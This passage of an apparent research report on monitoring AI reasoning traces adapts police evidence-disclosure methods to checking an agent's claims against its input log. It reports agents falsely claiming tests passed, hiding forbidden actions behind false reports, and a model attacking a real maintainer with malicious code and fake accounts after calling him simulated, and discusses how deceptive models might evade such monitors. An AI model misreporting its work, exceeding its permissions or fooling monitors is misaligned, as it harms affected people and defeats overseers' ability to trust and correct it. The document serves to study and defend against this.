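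Checkable detail could still be a weaker sign of truth in a model that has no fear of being caught. An agent that ran the tests may copy figures from their output into its trace, while an agent that skipped them has no figures to copy and may write only that everything works. Models could also have learned from human writing to be vague when covering something up. A developer could test both possibilities by collecting honest and misleading traces on the same tasks and comparing how many claims about the input each contains. Any difference might disappear in a model that had learned how its monitor worked.

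The lack of fear could help claim checks, because a model that isn't guarding its words might give a monitor much more to check. Claim checks depend on misleading traces containing claims that the input record can confirm or refute, and a guarded speaker makes fewer of those. Even the Amsterdam liars, who had been warned, gave nearly four verifiable details each in about 150 words. Some of those details were probably true, since the liars marked about a third of what they had written as truthful. An investigator would therefore have needed to check the details on which the alibi depended.

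Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that their coding could also be used to pick out individual propositions to check against the facts. For traces, this looks like a better use of verifiability than adding up a score. A statement that line 40 sets a time limit is weak evidence of honesty, but the monitor knows exactly which line to read to check it.

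## Comparing a statement with evidence

An investigator can compare what a suspect says with the evidence. Researchers call a conflict between the two a statement-evidence inconsistency. Having the evidence doesn't help much by itself. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) gave 30 police officers a case file and let each question a student who either had or had not taken part in a staged drug deal. The officers averaged almost 22 years of experience and could ask whatever they liked. They judged 56.7% of the suspects correctly, not significantly better than guessing.

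One likely reason is that interviewers often reveal their evidence to the suspect. Hartwig cites a study of 182 American interrogations, in which the police typically began by presenting their evidence. A guilty suspect who hears that a camera filmed him in a shop can make up an innocent reason for being there. His story then fits the evidence, so the interviewer can judge little except his manner.

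### How the technique works

Hartwig and other researchers at the University of Gothenburg developed the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, in which the interviewer discloses the evidence last. The interviewer first thinks of innocent explanations for each item of evidence. Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Interrogation*, advise using evidence that suggests wrongdoing without proving it, since conclusive proof would make the technique unnecessary.

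The interview begins with an open request, such as "Tell me everything you did last Friday". The interviewer lets the suspect finish without mentioning the evidence, then asks more specific questions that bear on the evidence without revealing it. Hartwig's training used the example of a suspect whose car had been seen near a crime scene. Interviewers learned to ask whether the suspect had a car, what it looked like, whether he had used it that day and where he had driven.

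These questions close off explanations the suspect might invent later. If he says the car stayed at home all day, he can't easily explain the sighting afterward by claiming he ran an errand nearby. The interviewer could also ask whether anyone had borrowed the car. An innocent suspect who did run an errand nearby can say so early, when the explanation is more convincing because he doesn't yet know about the sighting.

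The interviewer discloses the evidence only after that, and then asks the suspect to explain any conflict. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues recommend doing this without accusing the suspect, because there may be a good explanation.

### Why a guilty suspect contradicts the evidence

Hartwig tested the order of disclosure in a mock theft with 64 students. The guilty students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. The innocent students visited the same shop for a task that required them to touch the briefcase. The evidence against every student was therefore the same, and all of it was true. Witnesses had seen the student in the shop, and the student's fingerprints were on the briefcase. This evidence could show who was guilty only if the guilty and innocent students talked about it differently.

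A thief who doesn't know about the fingerprints can leave out the shop when the interviewer asks about his day, but if he is asked whether he touched a briefcase there, he has to admit it or deny it. Admitting it connects him with the theft whatever the interviewer knows, while denying it hurts him only if the interviewer can show that he is lying. He has seen no sign of that, so denial looks safer, and he contradicts evidence that he doesn't know exists.

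If he had heard about the fingerprints first, a denial would have failed, but he could have said he moved the briefcase to reach a shelf. An innocent visitor has less reason to hide anything and will probably mention the briefcase or confirm touching it. In a later experiment, Hartwig asked suspects about their strategies. Innocent suspects most often said they had told the truth as it happened, and many believed their innocence would show.

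The students mostly behaved as this reasoning predicts. When interviewers disclosed the evidence at the start, thieves and innocent visitors mentioned it equally often in their free accounts, and both groups rarely contradicted it. When interviewers disclosed it at the end, the thieves mentioned it less often and contradicted it more.

Other students then watched the interviews on video. They judged 61% of the suspects correctly when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late and 42% when the interviewer disclosed it early. With late disclosure they recognised 68% of the lies but only 54% of the truths, so a verdict of "lying" multiplied the odds that a suspect was lying by only about 1.5. Hartwig suggests that the students noticed when a statement conflicted with the evidence but did not take agreement as a sign of honesty.

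The thief reasons as he does because he doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has, and a suspect who has learned about the technique may reason differently. The thief's reasoning may also not apply to a model, because the model has received everything in its input record, so no evidence might be hidden from it.

### The training experiment

Hartwig's next experiment, published with colleagues in 2006, tested whether police trainees could learn the technique. Each of 82 trainees read a case file and questioned one mock suspect in a similar theft. Half had first spent about three hours learning to plan their questions, withhold the evidence and ask about it indirectly. The rest interviewed as they saw fit.

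The trained interviewers judged 35 of 41 suspects correctly (85.4%), and the untrained ones 23 of 41 (56.1%). The trained interviewers identified 86% of liars and wrongly judged 15% of truth tellers to be lying, so their verdict of "lying" multiplied the odds that a suspect was lying by 5.7. The untrained interviewers identified 55% of liars and misjudged 43% of truth tellers, so their verdict of "lying" multiplied the odds by only 1.3.

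The training seems to have worked in two ways. Liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, while truth tellers did not. Trained interviewers also tended to judge a suspect as lying when the statement conflicted with the evidence, but untrained interviewers' judgments were not significantly related to such conflicts.

This was still a small experiment. With 41 interviews, the 95% confidence interval for the trained group's accuracy runs from about 72% to 93%. The suspects were students, the case was simple, and Hartwig did not test whether the skill lasted.

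A 2016 American experiment had weaker results. According to Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues, whose team includes two of the technique's developers, trained interviewers were right 65% of the time and untrained ones 43%. The improvement is substantial, but part of it comes from the untrained group doing worse than chance. The trained group's accuracy was also below the 68% that Hartwig and Bond estimated for statistical combinations of cues. The American researchers suggested that many of their interviewers were experienced professionals with established habits and may be harder to train than novices.

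### What the pooled studies show

Hartwig and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of this research in 2014. Oleszkiewicz and Watson updated it in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) and added studies of gradual disclosure. They found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and that guilty suspects did so more when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than early.

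Oleszkiewicz and Watson also found indications of small-study effects and urged considerable caution about the size of some of their results. A small-study effect means that smaller experiments tend to report larger differences, often because researchers publish significant results more readily than nonsignificant ones. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with d = 0.28 for groups of 100. If the true effect were 0.4, the small experiments that reached significance would all overstate it, and so would a meta-analysis based on them.

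Hartwig's training experiment had about 20 suspects in each combination of guilt and training. It found a large difference in accuracy, but the American result suggests that 85% is nearer the top of the technique's range than the middle. The evidence that late disclosure makes guilty people contradict themselves more is stronger than the evidence for any particular accuracy figure.

### Gradual disclosure and the strength of evidence

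Interviewers can also reveal a single piece of evidence in stages. They can plan these stages with the Evidence Framing Matrix, varying how strong the source sounds and how specific the information is. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues illustrate it with a robbery. The interviewer might first say that the police have information that the suspect recently visited a liquor store in Jersey City, and later that security footage shows him at a particular address there on Friday 25 September.

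*Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* (Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues, 2013) compared staged disclosure with early disclosure and with late disclosure all at once, using a mock theft with 195 participants. Staged disclosure produced the clearest difference between guilty and innocent suspects, especially in how far their statements conflicted with the evidence. Late disclosure all at once produced a smaller but significant difference. Staged disclosure also lets a guilty suspect adjust the story as the evidence comes out, which can make the statement contradict itself.

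Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, asked 101 people to play a suspect who was guilty of theft and wanted to appear innocent. Interviewers questioned them by video and disclosed either weak or strong evidence, early or late. Late disclosure again led suspects to contradict the evidence and change their stories more often. The strength of the evidence had no clear effect, but participants did not consistently see the "strong" evidence as stronger, so strength may still matter. Because every suspect was guilty, the experiment can't show whether late disclosure made guilt easier to recognise.

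### Practising on simulated suspects

Training interviewers is usually expensive because it requires instructors and role-players. In *Using large language model based AI suspects*, Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the role-players with two characters built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They instructed the characters to leave out or deny incriminating facts until the interviewer presented evidence from a strong source, and then to admit them.

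The study involved 78 interviewers, none of them selected for police experience, and 78 people who played suspects. A third of the interviewers received written and video instruction. Another third received the same instruction, then questioned both AI suspects and received feedback. The rest had no training. Each interviewer then had up to ten minutes to question a human suspect about explosives left in a backpack at a railway station.

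Both kinds of training led interviewers to disclose evidence in stages more often, and lying suspects produced more inconsistencies as a result. Interviewers who had practised on the AI suspects judged human suspects more accurately than untrained interviewers did, but their advantage over interviewers who had received only instruction was not robust. Only the practice group received feedback, so any extra benefit could have come from the feedback rather than the simulation.

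An earlier study by the same group produced more striking figures: interviewers who received instruction and feedback were right in 87.5% of their second interviews, compared with 41.7% for untrained ones. But the suspects were computer-generated, and the researchers had designed them to lie and tell the truth in the ways the technique predicts. The study therefore shows that people can learn to recognise the predicted pattern, but provides little evidence of how often real suspects follow it. The 2026 study was a better test because its human suspects were free to choose their own strategies.

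Practice of this kind might also teach interviewers to treat any conflict with the evidence as a sign of lying. Both AI suspects in the 2026 study were liars, so interviewers never practised on an honest suspect whose account conflicted with the evidence. Real interviews are also less predictable than laboratory ones, so *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, recommends training interviewers to adapt their disclosure to the situation rather than just follow a protocol.

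### When an inconsistency misleads

The more often honest people contradict the evidence, the less a contradiction suggests lying, and the same is true of failed claim checks. Innocent suspects can contradict the evidence because they misremember, because they are hiding an unrelated secret, or because the evidence is wrong.

Honest people can be wrong about where they were. CREST, a British centre for security research, notes in a guide for interviewers that some inconsistencies are a natural result of how people remember. An honest suspect might forget a brief stop at a shop or place it on the wrong day, and camera footage would contradict the alibi.

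The mock-theft experiments give little idea of how often this happens. Their suspects had to describe a distinctive task they had just done for a study, whereas the police may ask someone about an ordinary afternoon several weeks earlier. So the innocent participants' accounts probably fitted the evidence better than many honest alibis would. Hartwig mentions a New Jersey man who spent nine years in prison for rape before a DNA test ruled him out. His conviction rested partly on investigators' belief that he had lied about his whereabouts.

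The way researchers count inconsistencies can make this problem worse. Li and colleagues counted omissions as well as denials, so "I can't remember exactly" could count as a conflict with the evidence. They acknowledged other researchers' warning that this could strengthen an interviewer's presumption of guilt, but considered it acceptable in their experiment because they knew who was lying, which an interviewer in a real case doesn't. A claim check on a reasoning trace avoids this mistake if it covers only the claims in the trace and doesn't count omissions as contradictions.

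Innocent suspects may also lie to hide something else. *Innocent of the crime under investigation* (Clemens and Grolig, 2019) studied 94 mock suspects who had been at a crime scene around the time of the crime but had not committed it. Half had been there for a lawful purpose and half to do something unlawful. Honesty was the most common strategy in both groups, but 26.1% of those with an unlawful purpose said they had planned to be deceptive.

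None of the suspects in the study had committed the crime under investigation, but some had done something else unlawful. Those suspects contradicted the evidence significantly more when interviewers used the Strategic Use of Evidence technique than when they did not. The technique drew out real deception about the other offence, which an interviewer could easily have mistaken for a sign of guilt. The study shows that disclosing evidence late can make some innocent people look worse, but not whether guilty suspects would have contradicted the evidence even more.

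Finally, the evidence itself may be wrong. In *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*, van Beek, Bull and Chen (2021) had 50 police interviewers question students about a missing smartphone. Thirty-two of the students had taken it and 18 had not. Most of the evidence was accurate, but one schoolmate had falsely told the police that the suspect had asked about selling a similar phone. The interviewers did not know that this statement was false.

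All 50 suspects truthfully denied the conversation, said that they distrusted the schoolmate and named other people they had been with at the time. Guilty and innocent suspects contradicted this evidence equally often, so the contradiction could not be used to tell them apart. Even so, only 11 interviewers clearly took up the new information, for example by saying that they would look into it. Another 35 responded neutrally, and four leaned towards the schoolmate's version.

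Some of the neutral interviewers were more open-minded than they appeared. In a questionnaire afterwards, eight wrote that the suspect could still be innocent, and three others wanted someone to investigate the schoolmate's claim. But one wrote that denying the conversation was very clearly a sign of lying. More experienced interviewers responded less well on average, though van Beek and colleagues suspect that this is due to older training rather than experience itself.

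Errors of this kind can have serious consequences. Van Beek and colleagues cite a register of 398 wrongful convictions in the UK between 1970 and 2016. Witness testimony was incorrect in 39% of them, and 19% involved false or misleading forensic evidence. Because the register contains only wrongful convictions, these percentages don't show how often such evidence is wrong in general.

An accurate report of a false document in a model's input record should still pass a claim check. If an agent reads the schoolmate's statement and writes that a witness reported a conversation about selling a phone, the check should mark this as supported because the statement does report one, even though the conversation never took place. The closer equivalent of faulty evidence is a faulty record, such as a log that omits a test run. With such a log, an agent could truthfully write that the tests had passed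 and still fail the check.

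## Which claims in a trace can be checked

Checking claims against the input can help catch misleading traces only if those traces make claims about the input. Models write many kinds of statements as they work, and only some of them can be checked against the input record.

An agent's record has roughly three parts: the task instructions, the history of the agent's actions and their results, and what the agent currently observes, such as a web page. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination in agents, also distinguishes these parts. A trace can misdescribe any of them. Much of the evidence below comes from agents' final reports to users, because researchers have studied the claims in those reports more closely than those in traces. The check for a claim such as "all tests pass" is the same whether the agent writes it in a report or in a trace.

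### Claims about inputs and actions

Quotations are the easiest claims to check, because a program can search the record for the exact words. Someone has to judge whether a paraphrase such as "the user is happy for me to change the settings" is a fair account of the user's message. A monitor also has to read the text around a quotation, because an accurate quotation can still mislead. If the user wrote "You can edit the config files once I've approved the plan", an agent could misstate its permission by quoting only the first six words.

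Checking a trace also means checking where the words came from. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies 339 claims that agents made about their work and then retracted or corrected when a user challenged them. In one case, the user pasted in some web page code, and the agent said it came from one part of the program when it matched another.

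Claims that something is absent take more work to check, because a single passage can refute them but only a full search can confirm them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports from 5,115 coding sessions with logs of what the agents had done. They counted a claim such as "I did not modify the config" as supported if no logged action touched the file. This rule is sensible, but a script can change a file whose name never appears in the log. Similarly, if an agent has opened only the first 200 lines of a file, it has no basis for writing that the file contains no passwords, and a checker can't confirm the claim from the record, which holds only those 200 lines.

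The log is most useful for checking reports of actions and tool results, because it is written by the software that runs the agent, not by the agent. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass," but its only commands had searched the text of the test files, and it had never run a test. Another agent said it had pushed its changes to a remote repository, but its log contained no push.

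A log entry can be genuine but concern the wrong version. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed its health check but was still running the version from before the fix. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, describes a similar case. GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final file differed from every version the model had run. All nine unsupported reports in that part of the test claimed that the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure were contradicted by the record. A monitor with limited time could therefore start with claims that something is finished.

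Claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", often go beyond what the log shows. Outcome claims made up 32% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted. A log can show that a test passed, but that may establish much less than the agent claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds in that test, and the agent told the user that it should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

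### Inferences, outside facts, plans and motives

An inference uses the inputs to reach a conclusion that they do not state. A monitor can check those inputs against the record, but it also needs a rule for how far the conclusion may go beyond them. Yang and colleagues needed such a rule when an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while their automated detector rejected it for lack of confirmation. The researchers' rule seems better for everyday monitoring, since agents rarely confirm every routine effect of a command.

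Yang and colleagues judged claims about causes more strictly. In a project with a sound problem, one assessment suggested that a component might not be receiving audio. The agent reported as fact that the component carried no audio and that this caused the silence. The researchers counted the claim as unsupported because nothing the agent had observed singled out that component.

A reader usually can't check claims about outside facts against the input record unless a user or a tool has supplied the evidence. For example, one agent stated that a program prints no completion message during a trial run. A reader could tell from the record that this was false once the user had pasted in trial-run output containing the message.

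A plan is neither true nor false when the model writes it. A monitor can check later whether the agent followed the plan, but a departure is weak evidence of a problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and that how far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether a developer later changed the agent's code.

The log doesn't record the model's motives, but a sentence about a motive often includes a claim about the input, which can be checked. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a money transfer that a website had supposedly requested. If the website made no such request, the stated motive is in doubt, but the model may still have had another reason for the transfer even if the website did request it.

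Checking a trace's claims against the input cannot catch a trace that misleads only about the model's plans or motives. Misleading traces probably contain claims about the input more often when the model is justifying something it should not do, because a justification usually appeals to a fact, such as the user's permission.

### The check as a procedure

A claim check has four steps.

1. **Extract the claims.** The monitor splits the trace into statements that each assert one thing and notes when the model wrote them. It sets aside plans, motives and any outside facts that the record doesn't cover. Repetitions of a claim count once.
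2. **Locate the relevant record.** For each claim, the monitor finds the passages that bear on it among the inputs the model had received by that point. *HANSEL* (2026), a tool for verifying the work of web agents, does something similar. It uses a language model to pick out the pages and snippets that contributed to an agent's answer.
3. **Compare.** Fixed rules can handle simple claims, while others need a language model or a person to read the passage.
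4. **Return a verdict.** The claim is supported, contradicted or unsupported. The monitor should attach the passage it relied on, so that a person can review the decision.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, used fixed rules to classify test results. A program searched each agent's commands for the names of standard test tools, then searched the output for reports of passes, failures and errors. If it found no clear result, it recorded the outcome as unknown. Small choices in such rules can change the results. The last tests had passed and the agent then claimed success in 61.3% of a set of runs under the original rules, and in 56.3% under an independent rewrite of the rules.

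The timing of a claim matters because a model can rely only on what it has already received. A later test result may show that an earlier claim was false, but not that the model had reason to know this when it wrote the claim.

Gaps in the record need separate treatment because "unsupported" should mean that the model had no basis for its claim, and a monitor missing part of the record can't tell whether it had one. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in agents, tells its judges to treat a missing or badly truncated source as unavailable, and not to assume that a model knew a fact just because it appeared in a tool response the model never received. Yang and colleagues set aside 56 of the 395 claims they collected because the records could not establish the state of the work.

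A developer may want a single number for each trace. Suppose a trace contains m checkable claims, c₁ to cₘ. Let g(cᵢ) be 1 if the verdict on claim cᵢ is "supported" and 0 if it is "contradicted" or "unsupported". The unsupported rate is

u = 1 − (1/m) Σ g(cᵢ),

where the sum runs over all m claims. This is the share of checkable claims that failed the check, and Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, use the same formula in scoring traces about molecules. When a trace contains no checkable claims, u has no value. A monitor should report that separately rather than treat the trace as clean.

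### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and adds "do not edit the config files". The agent changes some code and runs the tests for the first time. The output is "3 failed, 41 passed". The agent's trace contains five statements.

| Statement in the trace | What the record contains | Verdict | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants the bug fixed | A request to fix the bug | Supported | 1 |
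| Config edits are allowed | "do not edit the config files" | Contradicted | 0 |
| All tests passed | "3 failed, 41 passed" | Contradicted | 0 |
| The failures predate my change | No test run from before the change | Unsupported | 0 |
| I chose this fix because it is the simplest | Nothing that could settle it | None (motive) | – |

The motive drops out, which leaves four checkable claims. One is supported, so u = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

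The agent may be right that the failures predate its change, and a developer could find out by running the tests on the old code. But even if the same three tests failed there, the agent had no basis for the claim when it wrote it. If the log from before the change were missing, the monitor should leave the claim out, and u would be 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

The agent also contradicts itself by writing both that all the tests passed and that there were failures. A monitor could notice this without the record, but it would need the test output to tell which statement was wrong.

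The rate counts every claim equally, regardless of importance. If the agent had also written four trivial truths, such as the name of the file it was editing, u would fall to 1 − 5/8, or 0.375, but the claim about config edits would still be false and is the one most likely to lead to harm. The rate also gives a contradicted claim the same weight as an unsupported one. A monitor should therefore keep the individual verdicts and look first at claims the agent then acted on.

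### Claims that the inputs are fake

Checking a claim against the record means assuming that the record is real, which is a problem when the claim is that the record is fake. For example, a model might write that a website it has reached is a simulation, or that another program is faking the results of its commands.

Such claims played a part in a security incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The model had stated that the people it was targeting were simulated parts of the exercise, but they were real people with no connection to the test.

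Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, followed up the incident with access to raw traces. In one experiment, they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which another model made up the tool results. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its trace that the tool results were fabricated. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models, including Mythos 5. These figures exclude traces that only raised the possibility.

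In these runs the claim was true, but a monitor with only the transcript might have marked it as contradicted because the output looked realistic. In the July incident the output was real, and the claim that the maintainer was simulated was false. The transcript alone may therefore not be enough to tell a true claim of fakery from a false one. The monitor also needs information about how the operator set up the environment, especially whether the agent's commands reached the real internet.

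An operator can give the monitor information about which tools are real. When all of them are, as is normal outside tests, the monitor can mark any claim that they are fake as contradicted. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models showed awareness of being in a simulation during internal use, so such claims may be uncommon outside tests. Tests are harder because they can mix real and simulated parts, as the July test did.

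A monitor can also check the reasons a model gives. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its most common bad argument for a simulation was that the project contained CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's AI models. The file did exist, but a human developer who uses an AI assistant would have one too, so it was no evidence of a simulation. The monitor should mark the claim about the file as supported and the conclusion as unsupported.

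The investigators tried a check of this kind. They gave another model, Opus 5, the tool calls and results from 25 simulated continuations of the attack, without Mythos 5's reasoning, and asked whether the results suggested a link between the maintainer and the exercise. Opus 5 found evidence against a link in 18 continuations, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. These counts provide little evidence of how often such a judge would be right, but the method separates the evidence from Mythos 5's account of it. That could matter in practice, since according to Järviniemi and colleagues, an Anthropic monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because Mythos 5's false reasoning made its actions look justified.

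On long tasks, software periodically replaces earlier material in the model's input with a summary, a step known as compaction. The summary in the July incident described real people as "personas", and a monitor that relied on it would have found support for the false claim. When a model writes such a summary, the monitor should treat it as more of the model's own text and check its statements against the original tool results.

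### The monitor's evidence and the interviewer's

A monitor with a complete record of the model's inputs can check far more of a reasoning trace than a police interviewer can usually check of a suspect's account, and it doesn't depend on a witness's memory. The interviewer usually has a few items of evidence, such as a fingerprint or a camera sighting, and much of the account may concern things that nobody recorded.

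But the interviewer's evidence works partly because the person being interviewed doesn't expect it, as with the fingerprints in Hartwig's mock theft. A model already has the contents of its input record, so a deceptive model could make its claims about the inputs match. Checking those claims could still catch a deceptive model that didn't do this, or a model that had misread or lost track of its inputs.

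Compaction can restore some of the monitor's advantage, because the stored record keeps details that the model may no longer see. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of coding-agent compaction, agents sometimes treated judgements in a summary as their own findings. They also claimed that the material they had after compaction included details that it did not. A monitor with the full record could spot these errors, but they are weak evidence that a model meant to mislead, because they resemble memory lapses more than lies.

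Evidence from outside the input record is more like the hidden fingerprint. For example, a server may keep its own log of an agent's requests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes coding tasks that each have a right solution, a shortcut that looks finished and a hidden check that the agent never sees. An agent that took the shortcut and reported success could not adjust its report to match the result of the hidden check.

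A developer can also look inside the model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime. The adapted version uses signs of recognition in a model's activations to distinguish an answer the model is hiding from one it never knew. It works on models that have not learned to evade it. The method could add evidence that reading the trace would not provide, but it tests what a model knows rather than whether a particular statement matches the inputs.

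### Asking for an account before showing the log

A passive monitor does not question the model, so it can check only the claims the model happens to write. If the agent in the worked example had edited the config files without mentioning them in its trace, the monitor would have had no permission claim to check.

Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Interactive Monitoring* that when a monitor questioned agents while they worked, the questions changed what the agents did next. The agents' answers did not consistently give later judges extra evidence.

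Questioning a copy of the model leaves the original run undisturbed. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 edits suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Some copies continued the task with simulated tools, while others answered questions about the situation. After about four edits, the copies that answered questions usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, the copies that continued the task attacked every time.

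Several other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three of them showed little or no gap between their answers and their behaviour. Comparing what a model says with what it does can reveal a problem even if every input claim in the trace is accurate.

Developers can also train a model to report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a second output, separate from the main answer, which training rewards only for honesty. If a model honestly admits to cheating on a test, the admission increases its reward. OpenAI found that models were less likely to confess honestly when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. Checking claims against the record could help with the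 confused cases, because it may reveal mistakes the model missed.

Researchers have started to borrow techniques directly from interviewing. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) discusses the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, among other methods, and adapts interrogation techniques to infer whether a model has seen a particular entity. This concerns what the model has learned rather than its work on a task.

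*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes what appears to be the closest experiment to asking an agent for its account before showing it the log. Agents used mock tools on tasks that sometimes forbade a particular action. Some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they hadn't. When refused, an agent might report that it had been unable to complete the action. In these cases, 80% of final reports were false when the agent received no added evidence, and 71% were false when the researchers inserted the true activity log before the agent wrote its report.

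When evidence was disclosed early, Hartwig's mock thieves rarely contradicted it, but most of the agents' reports stayed false even when the agents could see the log. The log added little, because the agents' context already contained the facts they needed for a truthful report. Ignorance of the evidence therefore can't explain the false reports.

The experiment compared two conditions and did not take the same agent through the steps of the police interview. A closer equivalent would take an account from an agent, show the same agent evidence it could not already see, such as a separate server log, and then ask it to explain any conflict.

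## How reliably a monitor compares a trace with its inputs

Claim checks are useful only if the monitor reads the input record correctly. It can check some claims with an exact rule, written as a short program that gives the same verdict every time. For the rest, it needs a language model to judge whether a passage supports the claim, and that judgement can be wrong. Researchers have tested both kinds of check, mostly on models' answers and reports and less often on traces.

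### Checks by exact rule

Rules work best on claims about tool calls. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs an agent issues a receipt for every call, with a signature the agent cannot forge. The receipt records the tool, the number of results and key facts such as an email's sender. A program compares the agent's statements with the receipts. If the agent writes that Alice sent five emails and the receipt records three, the claim fails the check. The program caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It added less than 15 milliseconds to each response.

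Comparing five with three is trivial, so the missed counts presumably came from failures to match a sentence with the right receipt. Basu asked the agents to tag each claim with the receipt it relied on, which they did 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. This assumes the agent isn't trying to evade the check. Basu also planted the errors in otherwise correct responses, and natural errors may be less clear-cut. Rules can do little to check inferences. If an agent writes that Alice seems worried about a deadline, the program can confirm that Alice sent emails but not that the emails sound worried.

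Rules do much worse on ordinary prose. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a company's paper, tested a program on 2,700 model responses in which people had marked any statement that the source contradicted or didn't support. The program looked for each response's details in the source, allowing for small differences in wording, and checked whether sums added up. The paper measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with an error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen response without one. Guessing gives 0.5, the program reached 0.64, and two language models reached about 0.85 and 0.84. The program did best on text written from structured records (0.67) and was barely better than guessing on summaries and answers to questions (about 0.57).

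Averaging the program's score with a language model's score was no better than using the language model alone. Sending each claim to the check that suits it would make more sense. Programs are well suited to checking tool calls, exact quotations, and claims in subjects such as chemistry, where they can compute many facts about a molecule directly.

Fixed rules can also be unreliable for checking numbers. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a fact-checking system, sold by their company, that combines three language models with a few fixed rules. One rule compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In their test, it wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. That was about 0.5% of each group, so a rejection by this rule was no evidence that a claim lacked support. Language models also have difficulty with numbers. The detector in *FinGround*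 (2026), a system for checking financial answers, did worst on numerical claims. Reconstructing the formula helped most with claims that involved a calculation.

### Checks by a language model

LLM-AggreFact is the main public test of how well models judge whether a document supports a claim. It contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source document and a human label. Models are scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing gives 50%.

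In November 2026 the best published average was 79.5%, which Hobbs and Hinson's system matched. They also tested a single general-purpose frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6%, accepting 79.7% of supported claims and rejecting 79.5% of unsupported ones. At those rates, a failed check makes the odds that a claim is unsupported about four times higher.

The system's scores varied widely across the 11 datasets. It scored 60% on ExpertQA, which is hard for every leading checker, and 91% on REVEAL, which is the most similar to a reasoning trace because it consists of reasoning chains. On REVEAL, it accepted 96.0% of supported claims and rejected 85.3% of unsupported ones, so a rejection multiplied the odds that a claim was unsupported by about 21.

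That is strong evidence about a single claim, but a trace can contain dozens. Suppose an honest trace makes 50 supported claims, and the monitor wrongly rejects 4% of supported claims. If its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. A monitor that raised an alarm at every failure would flag most long honest traces. It would do better to recheck each failed claim before raising the alarm.

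The benchmark also makes the task easier by supplying the relevant document, so the system doesn't have to find it. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 81% on documents of under 200 words and 77% on those of 800 words or more. An agent's input record can run to millions of tokens, and a monitor has to find the right passage before it can check the trace against it.

Some of the apparent errors come from the human labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a name for Manchester United. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.0 to 86.0 out of 100. Part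 of that rise comes from the method, because the researchers re-examined labels only where at least one model had disagreed with them, so every correction moved a label towards a model's verdict.

People find this work hard too. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) reports that unaided PhD-level specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of a set of checkable claims from AI-written research reports. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over several rounds in which they reviewed disputed verdicts and the evidence for them. The paper's automated checker reached 83.4%. Claims in research reports are probably harder to check than claims about a stored record, because the evidence may be anywhere. But the specialists' improvement supports attaching the relevant passage to each verdict.

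### A jury that had the reference answer

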